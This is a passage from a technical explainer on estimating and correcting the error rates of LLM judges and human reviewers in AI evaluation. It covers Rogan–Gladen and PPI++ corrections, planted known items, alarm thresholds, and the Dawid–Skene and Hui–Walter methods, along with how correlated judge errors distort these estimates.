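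Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out small adjustments, the variance of the corrected share is

[ p(1−p)/n + (1−π)² · a(1−a)/n₀ + π² · r(1−r)/n₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of judged answers. If the judge's rates come from 100 wrong and 100 correct known items, the interval in the example runs from about 39 to 60 percent. Judging more answers barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the known items.

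Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these same two rates. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true share, except at a few values, while the corrected one contained it about 95 percent of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the corrected intervals were also reliable but averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the known items between the two classes. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio of wrong to correct items is about (1/p − 1)·√(a/r), where p is the judge's pass rate, a is its false accept rate and r is its false reject rate. When a judge passes 90 percent of answers, the false reject rate applies to far more answers than the false accept rate does, so most of the known items should be correct ones. This ratio suits estimating a pass rate, but a team setting voting weights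 still needs enough wrong items to measure false accepts.

### When the judge adds anything

A team with 200 known items could ignore the judge and simply count how many of them are correct. In the example, this gives a narrower interval than the correction does:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | ±3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% | ±10 points |
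| The 200 known items alone | 50% | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6 points |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest margin and is the only estimate whose interval misses the true value.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats the known items alone, assuming it has unlimited answers to judge. If its two error rates are equal and half of the answers are correct, it helps only when both rates are below 14.6 percent. With both rates at TRUST's 5 percent, it helps whenever between 6 and 94 percent of answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier collection.

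PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, combines the judge's verdicts with answers already known to be right or wrong. It starts with the share of known answers that are correct, then adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all answers and its pass rate on the known ones. It uses the λ that minimizes variance, which is near zero for a useless judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

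PPI++ needs the items with known answers to be a random sample of the answers under study. If they come from an earlier batch with a different share of correct answers, PPI++ is biased, but Lee and colleagues show that the older Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid, provided the judge's false accept and false reject rates have not changed.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction after using GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of the same paper as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. Those three mistakes matter a great deal if similar pairs are rare. If GPT-5.4 had labelled 5 percent of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2 percent. But 3 out of 94 is consistent with a true false-positive rate from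 1 to 9 percent, and any rate of 5 percent or more would reduce the corrected share to zero. The researchers include this uncertainty in their intervals by recalculating the result 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and GPT-5.4's two rates.

When a judge reports no faults, there is no count to adjust for the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* concludes that if a judge misses most faults, a reported rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate, which only independent human checks can establish.

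### Comparing two models

Corrections can be badly wrong when a team measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets.

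| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| PPI++, separate known items for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Using separate known items for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though the estimate was about 10 points too high.

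Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference means that the models can't share error rates, but the lack of one doesn't prove that they can. In the maths result, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap that didn't exist. A team choosing between two models therefore needs items with known answers from both.

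### Why rates go stale

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an auditor's error rates depend on the model under test. In the study, 15 models judged one another's answers without a reference answer. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false accept rate was therefore 32 percent for the weak model and 83 percent for the stronger one.

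Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the drop. They found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models' mistakes were more likely to run consistently through the whole solution, which made it look sound.

This experiment compared two different models rather than following one model as it improved. Gupta and Joshi think the same probably happens during training, but note that there is little direct evidence. They cite one training run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a rubric, and the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

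Correcting a judge's pass rate with outdated error rates can make the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose a team tests Qwen2.5-72B as a judge on a weak model's answers and finds a false accept rate of 32 percent and a false reject rate of 5 percent. The team then uses it to judge a stronger model that is right 80 percent of the time. If the false accept rate is now 83 percent and the false reject rate is still 5 percent, the judge passes 92.6 percent of the answers. Correcting with the old rates raises the estimate to 96.2 percent, further from the true 80 percent.

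Rates also change when an auditor changes. A provider may update the model behind a judge, someone may reword its prompt, and human reviewers tire or leave. The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Judge's model, prompt or settings | the judge, on the existing known items |
| Version of a checking program | the program, on the existing known items |
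| Reviewers' fatigue, staffing or pay | reviewers, on known items within their normal work |
| Model under test | every auditor, on new known items from that model |
| Mix of easy and hard items | nothing, if the team has a rate for each group and reweights them |

Rerunning the old known items takes little work and catches changes in an auditor. It can't show whether a new model makes mistakes that are harder to see, because the old items don't contain any. Gupta and Joshi recommend that teams training a model measure both error rates on that model's answers at the start and end of training.

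### Planted items

A team can monitor auditors between full measurements by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work. Planted items have to look like the rest, since a reviewer who recognises them may take more care. Some should be crudely wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which LLM judges read answers that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B passed 80.6 percent of them on average and GPT-4o passed 14.6 percent.

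Planted items also offer a better basis for reputation. In TRUST, a human reviewer's score moves up after each correct vote and down after each incorrect one:

new score = (1−γ) · old score + γ · (1 if the vote was correct, otherwise 0)

When nobody knows the right verdict, the network can only compare a vote with the majority's, so the score measures agreement with the majority. The score would measure accuracy if the network updated it only on planted items, whose right verdicts are already known.

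Even then, the score would be noisy. With γ = 0.1, it is about as precise as an average of the last 19 votes. A reviewer with a steady accuracy of 70 percent would often have a score anywhere between 50 and 90 percent, which is too imprecise to justify a fine.

### Alarms

A team can use planted items as an alarm by deciding in advance how many mistakes are too many. Suppose reviewers normally pass 10 percent of wrong items and see 50 planted wrong items a week. If the alarm is set to go off when they pass 10 or more, it will do so by chance in 2.4 percent of weeks. If reviewers start passing 20 percent of wrong items, it will go off in 56 percent of weeks, so the team would usually notice within two weeks.

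A running total carries evidence over from earlier weeks, so it eventually catches a small but lasting increase in mistakes that a weekly count might never flag. Each false accept on a planted item adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 to the total, and each correct rejection subtracts 0.12. The total never falls below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it passes a chosen limit.

Automatic checkers also need their error rates monitored. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that sends about 10 percent of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small LLM verifier, which gives a running estimate of the checker's false reject rate. The estimate includes the verifier's own mistakes, so people would still have to check some of those rejections.

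### Auditing unanimous verdicts

Many teams send items to an expert only when auditors disagree. This saves money but misses mistakes that all the auditors share. In Kohli's main test, 9.1 percent of unanimous verdicts were wrong, so an expert should also check a random sample of them.

Suppose a panel is unanimous on 900 of 1,000 items. An expert checks all 100 split verdicts and finds 30 wrong, then checks 45 of the unanimous ones and finds 2 wrong. Each unanimous verdict checked represents 20, so the estimated total is 30 + 2 × 20 = 70 wrong verdicts, or 7 percent. Dividing the 32 mistakes by the 145 items checked would overstate the error rate at 22 percent, because the expert checked every split verdict but only one in 20 unanimous ones.

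Two mistakes in 45 is weak evidence, and the true number of wrong unanimous verdicts could be anywhere from about 5 to 136. A larger sample would narrow this range. To claim that fewer than 1 percent of its unanimous verdicts are wrong, a team would need to check about 300 of them without finding a mistake, according to the 3/n rule.

### Stress tests

Measured error rates are always somewhat uncertain, so a team should recalculate its results over the range of rates consistent with its data. Huang and colleagues do this for TRUST's human error rate but give no range for programs or LLM judges.

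The table fills that gap for the election problem. A sound solution passes its first audit only if all six items pass, two checked by humans, two by LLM judges and two by programs. At TRUST's assumed error rates, a sound solution passes 14.6 percent of the time. Each row changes the error rate of one auditor type and keeps the other two at TRUST's values. Human and LLM panels have five seats and a quorum of four, adversaries hold 10 percent of human seats, and false accept and false reject rates are equal. All copies of a program vote the same way, while other auditors err independently.

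| Error rate varied | Range | Sound solution passes | Wrong item passes that type's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5% to 40% | 68% to 6% | 0.2% to 14% |
| LLM judges | 1% to 20% | 15% to 8% | under 0.001% to 0.7% |
| Programs | 0% to 10% | 15% to 12% | 0% to 10% |

The human error rate affects whether a sound solution passes far more than the other rates do, so it is the most urgent to measure if people complain that TRUST rejects good work. The program error rate matters more for letting mistakes through. A program that passes 10 percent of wrong items will do so no matter how many copies of it vote, but five independent LLM judges that each pass 20 percent will almost never all pass the same one.

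The LLM row is also the most optimistic, because it assumes that the judges err independently. With the correlation of 0.391 from Kohli's panel, an LLM panel at a 5 percent error rate passes about 2 percent of wrong items, which is more than an independent panel passes at a 20 percent error rate. A stress test that varies only the error rates would not show this effect, so it should also vary the correlation.

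## Estimating error rates from the votes alone

Establishing the correct verdict on a hard proof can take an expert hours, whereas an evaluation team collects thousands of ordinary votes anyway. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used patterns of agreement among votes to estimate how often each voter is wrong, without knowing any of the correct answers. This works when voters err independently, but it can rank them in the wrong order when they share mistakes.

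### Three auditors and no answers

Score a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. The product of two auditors' votes is then +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Suppose that auditors 1 and 2 err independently, at rates e₁ and e₂ that are the same on correct and wrong items. Over many items, the average product is

m₁₂ = (1−2e₁)(1−2e₂)

Multiplying two auditors' votes on the same item cancels the true verdict. Each vote equals the true verdict (+1 or −1) times +1 if the auditor is right and −1 if not, and the true verdict times itself is always 1.

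Three auditors give three such averages, which is enough to find three error rates:

1 − 2e₁ = √( m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃ )

If two LLM judges each have an error rate of 5 percent and a human reviewer has one of 30 percent, the average product of their votes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the two LLMs and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for each LLM with the human. Someone who sees only these averages can recover the error rates. For each LLM, √(0.81 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.9, which gives an error rate of 5 percent. For the human, √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.81) = 0.4, which gives 30 percent.

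Two auditors are not enough to determine the error rates, because an average of 0.36 fits both a pair with error rates of 5 and 30 percent and a pair who are each wrong 20 percent of the time. Even with three auditors, the votes that fit error rates of 5 percent for the LLMs and 30 percent for the human also fit rates of 95 and 70 percent. To rule out the second solution, a team has to assume that most of its auditors do better than chance. The formula also fails if an auditor's error rate is exactly 50 percent, because it then divides by zero.

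When the assumptions hold, the estimates are fairly precise. With 500 items, the 95 percent margin of error in this example is about 4.3 points for the human, compared with 4.0 points if the correct label for every item were known. For each LLM it is 3.7 points, about twice what it would be with known labels.

### When false accepts and false rejects differ

Three auditors who pass everything agree on every item, so the formula above would make them all perfect. The remedy is to subtract the agreement that the auditors' pass rates alone would produce. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The covariance c₁₂ is the share of items that both auditors pass, minus the product of their two pass rates. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give its value for independent errors:

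c₁₂ = π(1−π) · J₁ · J₂

Here π is the base rate and J is Youden's J, one minus the sum of an auditor's false accept and false reject rates. Auditors who pass everything have a J of zero, so their covariances are zero and the method correctly gives no estimate.

Three auditors now have seven unknowns: two error rates each, plus the base rate. The votes supply three pass rates, three covariances and one more quantity, T, the average product of all three votes after subtracting each auditor's pass rate. Ameur and colleagues show that T = π(1−π)(1−2π)·J₁J₂J₃. Squaring T and dividing by the covariances removes the auditors from the equation:

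T² / (c₁₂ · c₁₃ · c₂₃) = 1/(π(1−π)) − 4

The right-hand side is 2.25 when either 80 or 20 percent of items are correct. If every J is positive, T is negative when most items are correct, so its sign shows which share is right. Once the share is known, the covariances give each J, and the pass rates then give the false accept and false reject rates.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Real panels can have more than three auditors, more than two possible verdicts and gaps where someone did not vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for such data. Their setting was medical, and the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes it as coding what doctors say about patient histories. For pass-or-fail votes, the method has four steps:

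1. Guess the verdict on every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the base rate and each auditor's false accept and false reject rates.
3. Put those rates into Bayes' theorem to get the probability that each item is correct.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and stop when the rates no longer change.

From the second round on, an item with an 80 percent chance of being correct counts as 0.8 of a correct item and 0.2 of a wrong one. For the two LLMs and the human, with half of the items correct, the first round gives estimated error rates of 4.8 percent for each LLM and 27.3 percent for the human. The second round gives 5.0 and 29.7 percent, and the estimates settle at 5 and 30 percent in later rounds.

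Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but a bad first guess can still lead to the mirror-image solution. The method gives each auditor one table of errors for all items, as if every item were equally hard. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how hard an item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

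### Two auditors and two populations

Two auditors' votes are enough to estimate their error rates if both vote on two groups of items with different base rates. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. They assume that errors are independent given the truth and that each test has the same error rates in both groups. That leaves six unknowns (four error rates and two base rates), which can be estimated from six independent frequencies, three from each group.

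An auditor's pass rate changes between the groups by the difference in the groups' base rates multiplied by the auditor's J. The auditor whose pass rate changes more is therefore better at telling correct items from wrong ones.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the school district group and 71.7 percent of the sanatorium group had the disease. Their estimated false negative rates were 3.4 percent for Mantoux and 3.1 percent for Tine. In an earlier study, 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture took both tests, and the false negative rates were 3.0 percent for Mantoux and 3.3 percent for Tine. These differences are well within sampling error. There was no similar check on the false positive rates.

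An LLM judge's error rates may differ between answers from a weak model and answers from a strong one, the obvious two groups to use in AI evaluation. Suppose that 40 percent of the weak model's answers and 80 percent of the strong model's are correct, and that a human reviewer misjudges 10 percent of both correct and wrong answers from each model. Suppose also that an LLM judge fails 5 percent of correct answers from either model. It passes 32 percent of the weak model's wrong answers and 83 percent of the strong model's, the rates Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B.

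On these votes, the Hui–Walter formulas put the LLM's false accept rate at 22 percent, which is below its true rate in both groups. They put the human's false reject rate at 24 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The formulas therefore work only if the two groups differ in base rate but not in how hard the mistakes are to spot, which is difficult to arrange.

### When two auditors share mistakes

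Suppose two LLM judges make identical mistakes on 30 percent of items, and a human reviewer independently errs on 30 percent. The LLMs always agree, so the average product of their votes is 1. Each LLM's average product with the human is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The formula gives √(1 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 1 for each LLM, which means an error rate of zero. For the human it gives √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, which means an error rate of 42 percent.

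All three auditors are equally accurate, but the estimates put the LLMs' accuracy at 100% and the human's barely above chance. If votes were weighted by these estimates, the LLMs' votes would override those of any number of human reviewers.

Even partly correlated mistakes can distort the estimates. In the table, every auditor's true error rate is 30 percent, and only the correlation between the two LLMs' errors changes.

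| Correlation between the LLMs' errors | Estimated LLM error rate | Estimated human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 36% |
| 0.391 (Kohli's panel) | 15% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |

This method can produce TRUST's figures even when they are false. Suppose that half of the items are correct, that two LLMs and a human are each wrong 20 percent of the time, and that the LLMs' errors have a correlation of 0.70. The average products are again 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36. Every pattern of votes is exactly as common as it would be with independent error rates of 5, 5 and 30 percent, so no analysis of the votes can tell the two cases apart. A team that used agreement to test whether LLM judges are more accurate than people would conclude that they are, even though all three auditors are equally accurate.

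Adding a second human would show that some auditors share mistakes, but not which auditors. Suppose this reviewer is also wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of everyone else. Then no set of error rates fits all the averages if we assume that errors are independent. But the same votes would also arise if the LLMs were independently wrong 5 percent of the time and the two humans were each wrong 30 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.24 between the humans' errors.

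### The failure in real data

On one of the datasets that Kohli used to test nine LLM judges, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7 percent of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0 percent. Adding judges doesn't remove the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in the same collection on which all 32 judges contradicted the human label. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one. A method that learns only from the votes will usually treat these unanimous mistakes as almost certainly correct.

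Li found that Dawid–Skene could be badly overconfident. On JudgeBench it was right on 70.9 percent of pairs, slightly more than a majority vote, but its log loss was 1.68. Lower is better, and giving each answer in every pair a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.69.

Repeated votes from one judge on the same question are the most extreme case of shared mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge 250 responses ten times each under three prompts. People had already determined whether each response matched its reference answer. Zhang and Martinez then estimated each model's error rates from its repeated votes alone, assuming that the ten votes were independent. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, the 95 percent interval for the false accept rate missed the true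 value, and the estimated sum of the two error rates was too low.

The repair gives each item its own probability of a pass vote and estimates how widely those probabilities vary around the averages for correct and wrong items. It needs one extra parameter and generally at least five votes per item. On the item set where half of the responses were correct, 90 percent of the new intervals for the false accept rate contained the true value, close to the intended 95 percent. The repair assumes a particular shape for the spread of probabilities, and it works poorly for models with a small J.

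### Judges of uneven reliability

Several methods from 2026 adapt these ideas to panels of LLM judges. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, deals with rating scales and small sets of items. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 probabilities per judge, which is a lot to learn from a few dozen items. AGORA uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers. The probability that judge i gives item j a rating of at least k is

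P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αᵢ·θⱼ − βᵢₖ)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, θⱼ is the item's unknown quality, and βᵢₖ describes how lenient the judge is. The reliability αᵢ measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and a judge who rates at random gets a value near zero and almost no influence. AGORA also learns how qualities such as coherence and relevance go together, so ratings of one help to estimate the other.

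Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten LLMs and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings of news summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings when only 50 items were available. It includes CARE, a method that allows for judges agreeing for reasons other than quality.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
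|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| CARE | 0.518 | 0.701 | 0.436 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

The gains are consistent but small. On the full collections, AGORA's lead over Dawid–Skene shrank to between 0.001 and 0.012. Ahn also proves that the advantage from using fewer parameters disappears when there are only two categories, so a team with pass-or-fail votes has much less to gain. AGORA assumes independent errors too, and Ahn warns that its scores inherit any bias all the judges share.

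Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, treat the judges as a jury that compares two texts at a time. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers text i to text j is

P(i over j) = σ( (sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ )

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the texts' qualities and σₖ is large for an unreliable judge. Much of the evidence about σₖ comes from the judge's consistency with itself. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once.

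Qian and colleagues tested eight small open-weight judges on SummEval. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave a rank correlation of 0.452 with human scores. Fitting a single quality ranking, with all judges weighted equally, raised it to 0.494, and weighting them by reliability raised it to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with the same kind of ranking, so the practical benefit of combining judges was not having to know in advance which one was best.

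The estimated reliabilities correlated more strongly with the judges' self-consistency (0.90) than with their actual performance (0.72). Self-consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since a judge who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

### Modelling the shared cause

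CARE, by Zhao and colleagues, accounts for shared mistakes by splitting the table of ratings into a few hidden factors that affect many judges and a remainder that links only some of them. The hidden factors might include the answer's quality and its length. Other researchers represent links between judges with Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets that influence their neighbours.

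Kohli cites an error reduction of up to 25 percent for CARE, but in Ahn's test with 50 items, CARE did no better than the mean. These models have more to estimate, so they need more data. But data alone can't show whether a factor on which all judges agree is correctness or a shared taste for long answers. Deciding which it is takes an assumption or some items with known answers.

Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range when the amount of dependence between judges is unknown. In one simulated example, 52.5 percent of items were correct, and the formula that assumes independent judges gave an estimate of 50.2 percent. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 41.3 to 59.7 percent. A range this wide is often not useful. The limit on dependence also has to come from outside the votes, for example from human checks.

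### Reliability item by item

A team may care less about a judge's average error rate than about which verdicts to trust. Ba and colleagues score the risk that a panel's majority verdict on a particular item is wrong, using three signals:

- how evenly the panel's preference is split
- how far each judge's stated probability departs from what the other judges' votes predict
- how much the probabilities change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the rubric

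The last signal can flag an item even when the vote is unanimous. In one example from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the same wrong answer, but their probabilities shifted so much when the two answers swapped places that the item ranked among the riskiest.

The table compares the panel's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half that each method rated least risky. The simpler method bases its risk rating only on how uncertain the panel's average probability is.

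| Benchmark | All items | Least risky half, three signals | Least risky half, panel uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

The HaluEval and MMLU results use only the first two signals, because the judges had seen only one version of each item. The last row is uncertain because each of its tests had only 40 items.

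The scores are useful for deciding what to send to an expert first. They don't measure how often the remaining verdicts are wrong, which the table shows can be from 6 to 24 percent of the time. They also can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes confidently under every wording.

### Anchoring the estimates with known items

A small number of items with known answers can help a team choose between error rates that votes alone can't distinguish, however many votes there are. In the example with two LLMs and two humans, each LLM is wrong either 20 percent or 5 percent of the time, so on 50 known items it would make about ten mistakes or two to three. If a team chose the 20 percent rate after six or more mistakes and the 5 percent rate otherwise, it would choose wrongly less than 5 percent of the time, whichever rate was true.

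Known items fit easily into the Dawid–Skene method. In step 3, the team fixes their probabilities at 1 or 0 and updates only the rest. Zhang and Martinez prove that known items also remove the mirror-image problem, so the method can handle a judge who is usually wrong. But they found that when a judge's J was small, known items improved estimates of the base rate, not the accuracy of verdicts on individual items.

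Human checks on a random sample of items can also replace the assumption that judges err independently. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues estimated the share of correct items from the votes of three judges. The estimates were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points when errors were independent and 3.4 points when the judges shared many mistakes. With human checks on a random 10 percent of items, the average error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. Ameur and colleagues recommend using such checks by default and treating estimates from the panel alone as a supplement.

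Checking the riskiest items instead of a random sample biases the result unless every item has some chance of selection and the team weights the checked items accordingly, as in the audit of unanimous verdicts. The reduction in variance can also be small. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, purely random checks gave only 7.7 percent more variance than the best possible selection.

Mistakes in the labels on the known items distort the anchor, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for them when the labellers' error rates are known. The correction assumes that the labellers and the judge don't make the same mistakes, so a team has to check that assumption too.

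Estimates from votes alone are reasonable when at least three auditors work in different ways, all do clearly better than chance, and the items are similar in difficulty. A program that runs tests, an LLM that reads the code and a person who tries to break it come closer to meeting these conditions than three LLMs do. The estimates can also reveal a sudden drop in one auditor's agreement with the others, which is worth investigating whatever the cause. They can't show whether one type of auditor is more accurate than another, because auditors of the same type are the most likely to share mistakes.

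### One rate per type or per auditor

Each program and each LLM judge should have its own false accept and false reject rates, because a team usually has only a few of them, each votes on many items, and rates within a type vary too much for an average to be useful. Reruns of the same program or model should count as a single auditor, or their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are.

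Error rates are harder to estimate for human reviewers in a paid pool, because there may be hundreds of them with a few dozen votes each. A good compromise is to start each reviewer at the pool's average and move the estimate towards the reviewer's own record as known items accumulate, using the formula for small groups. If reviewers' true error rates average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pool's average should count as much as 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² − 1 = 20 known items. A reviewer who got 2 of 20 known items wrong would then have an estimated error rate of 20 percent, halfway between the pool's 30 percent and the reviewer's own 10 percent.
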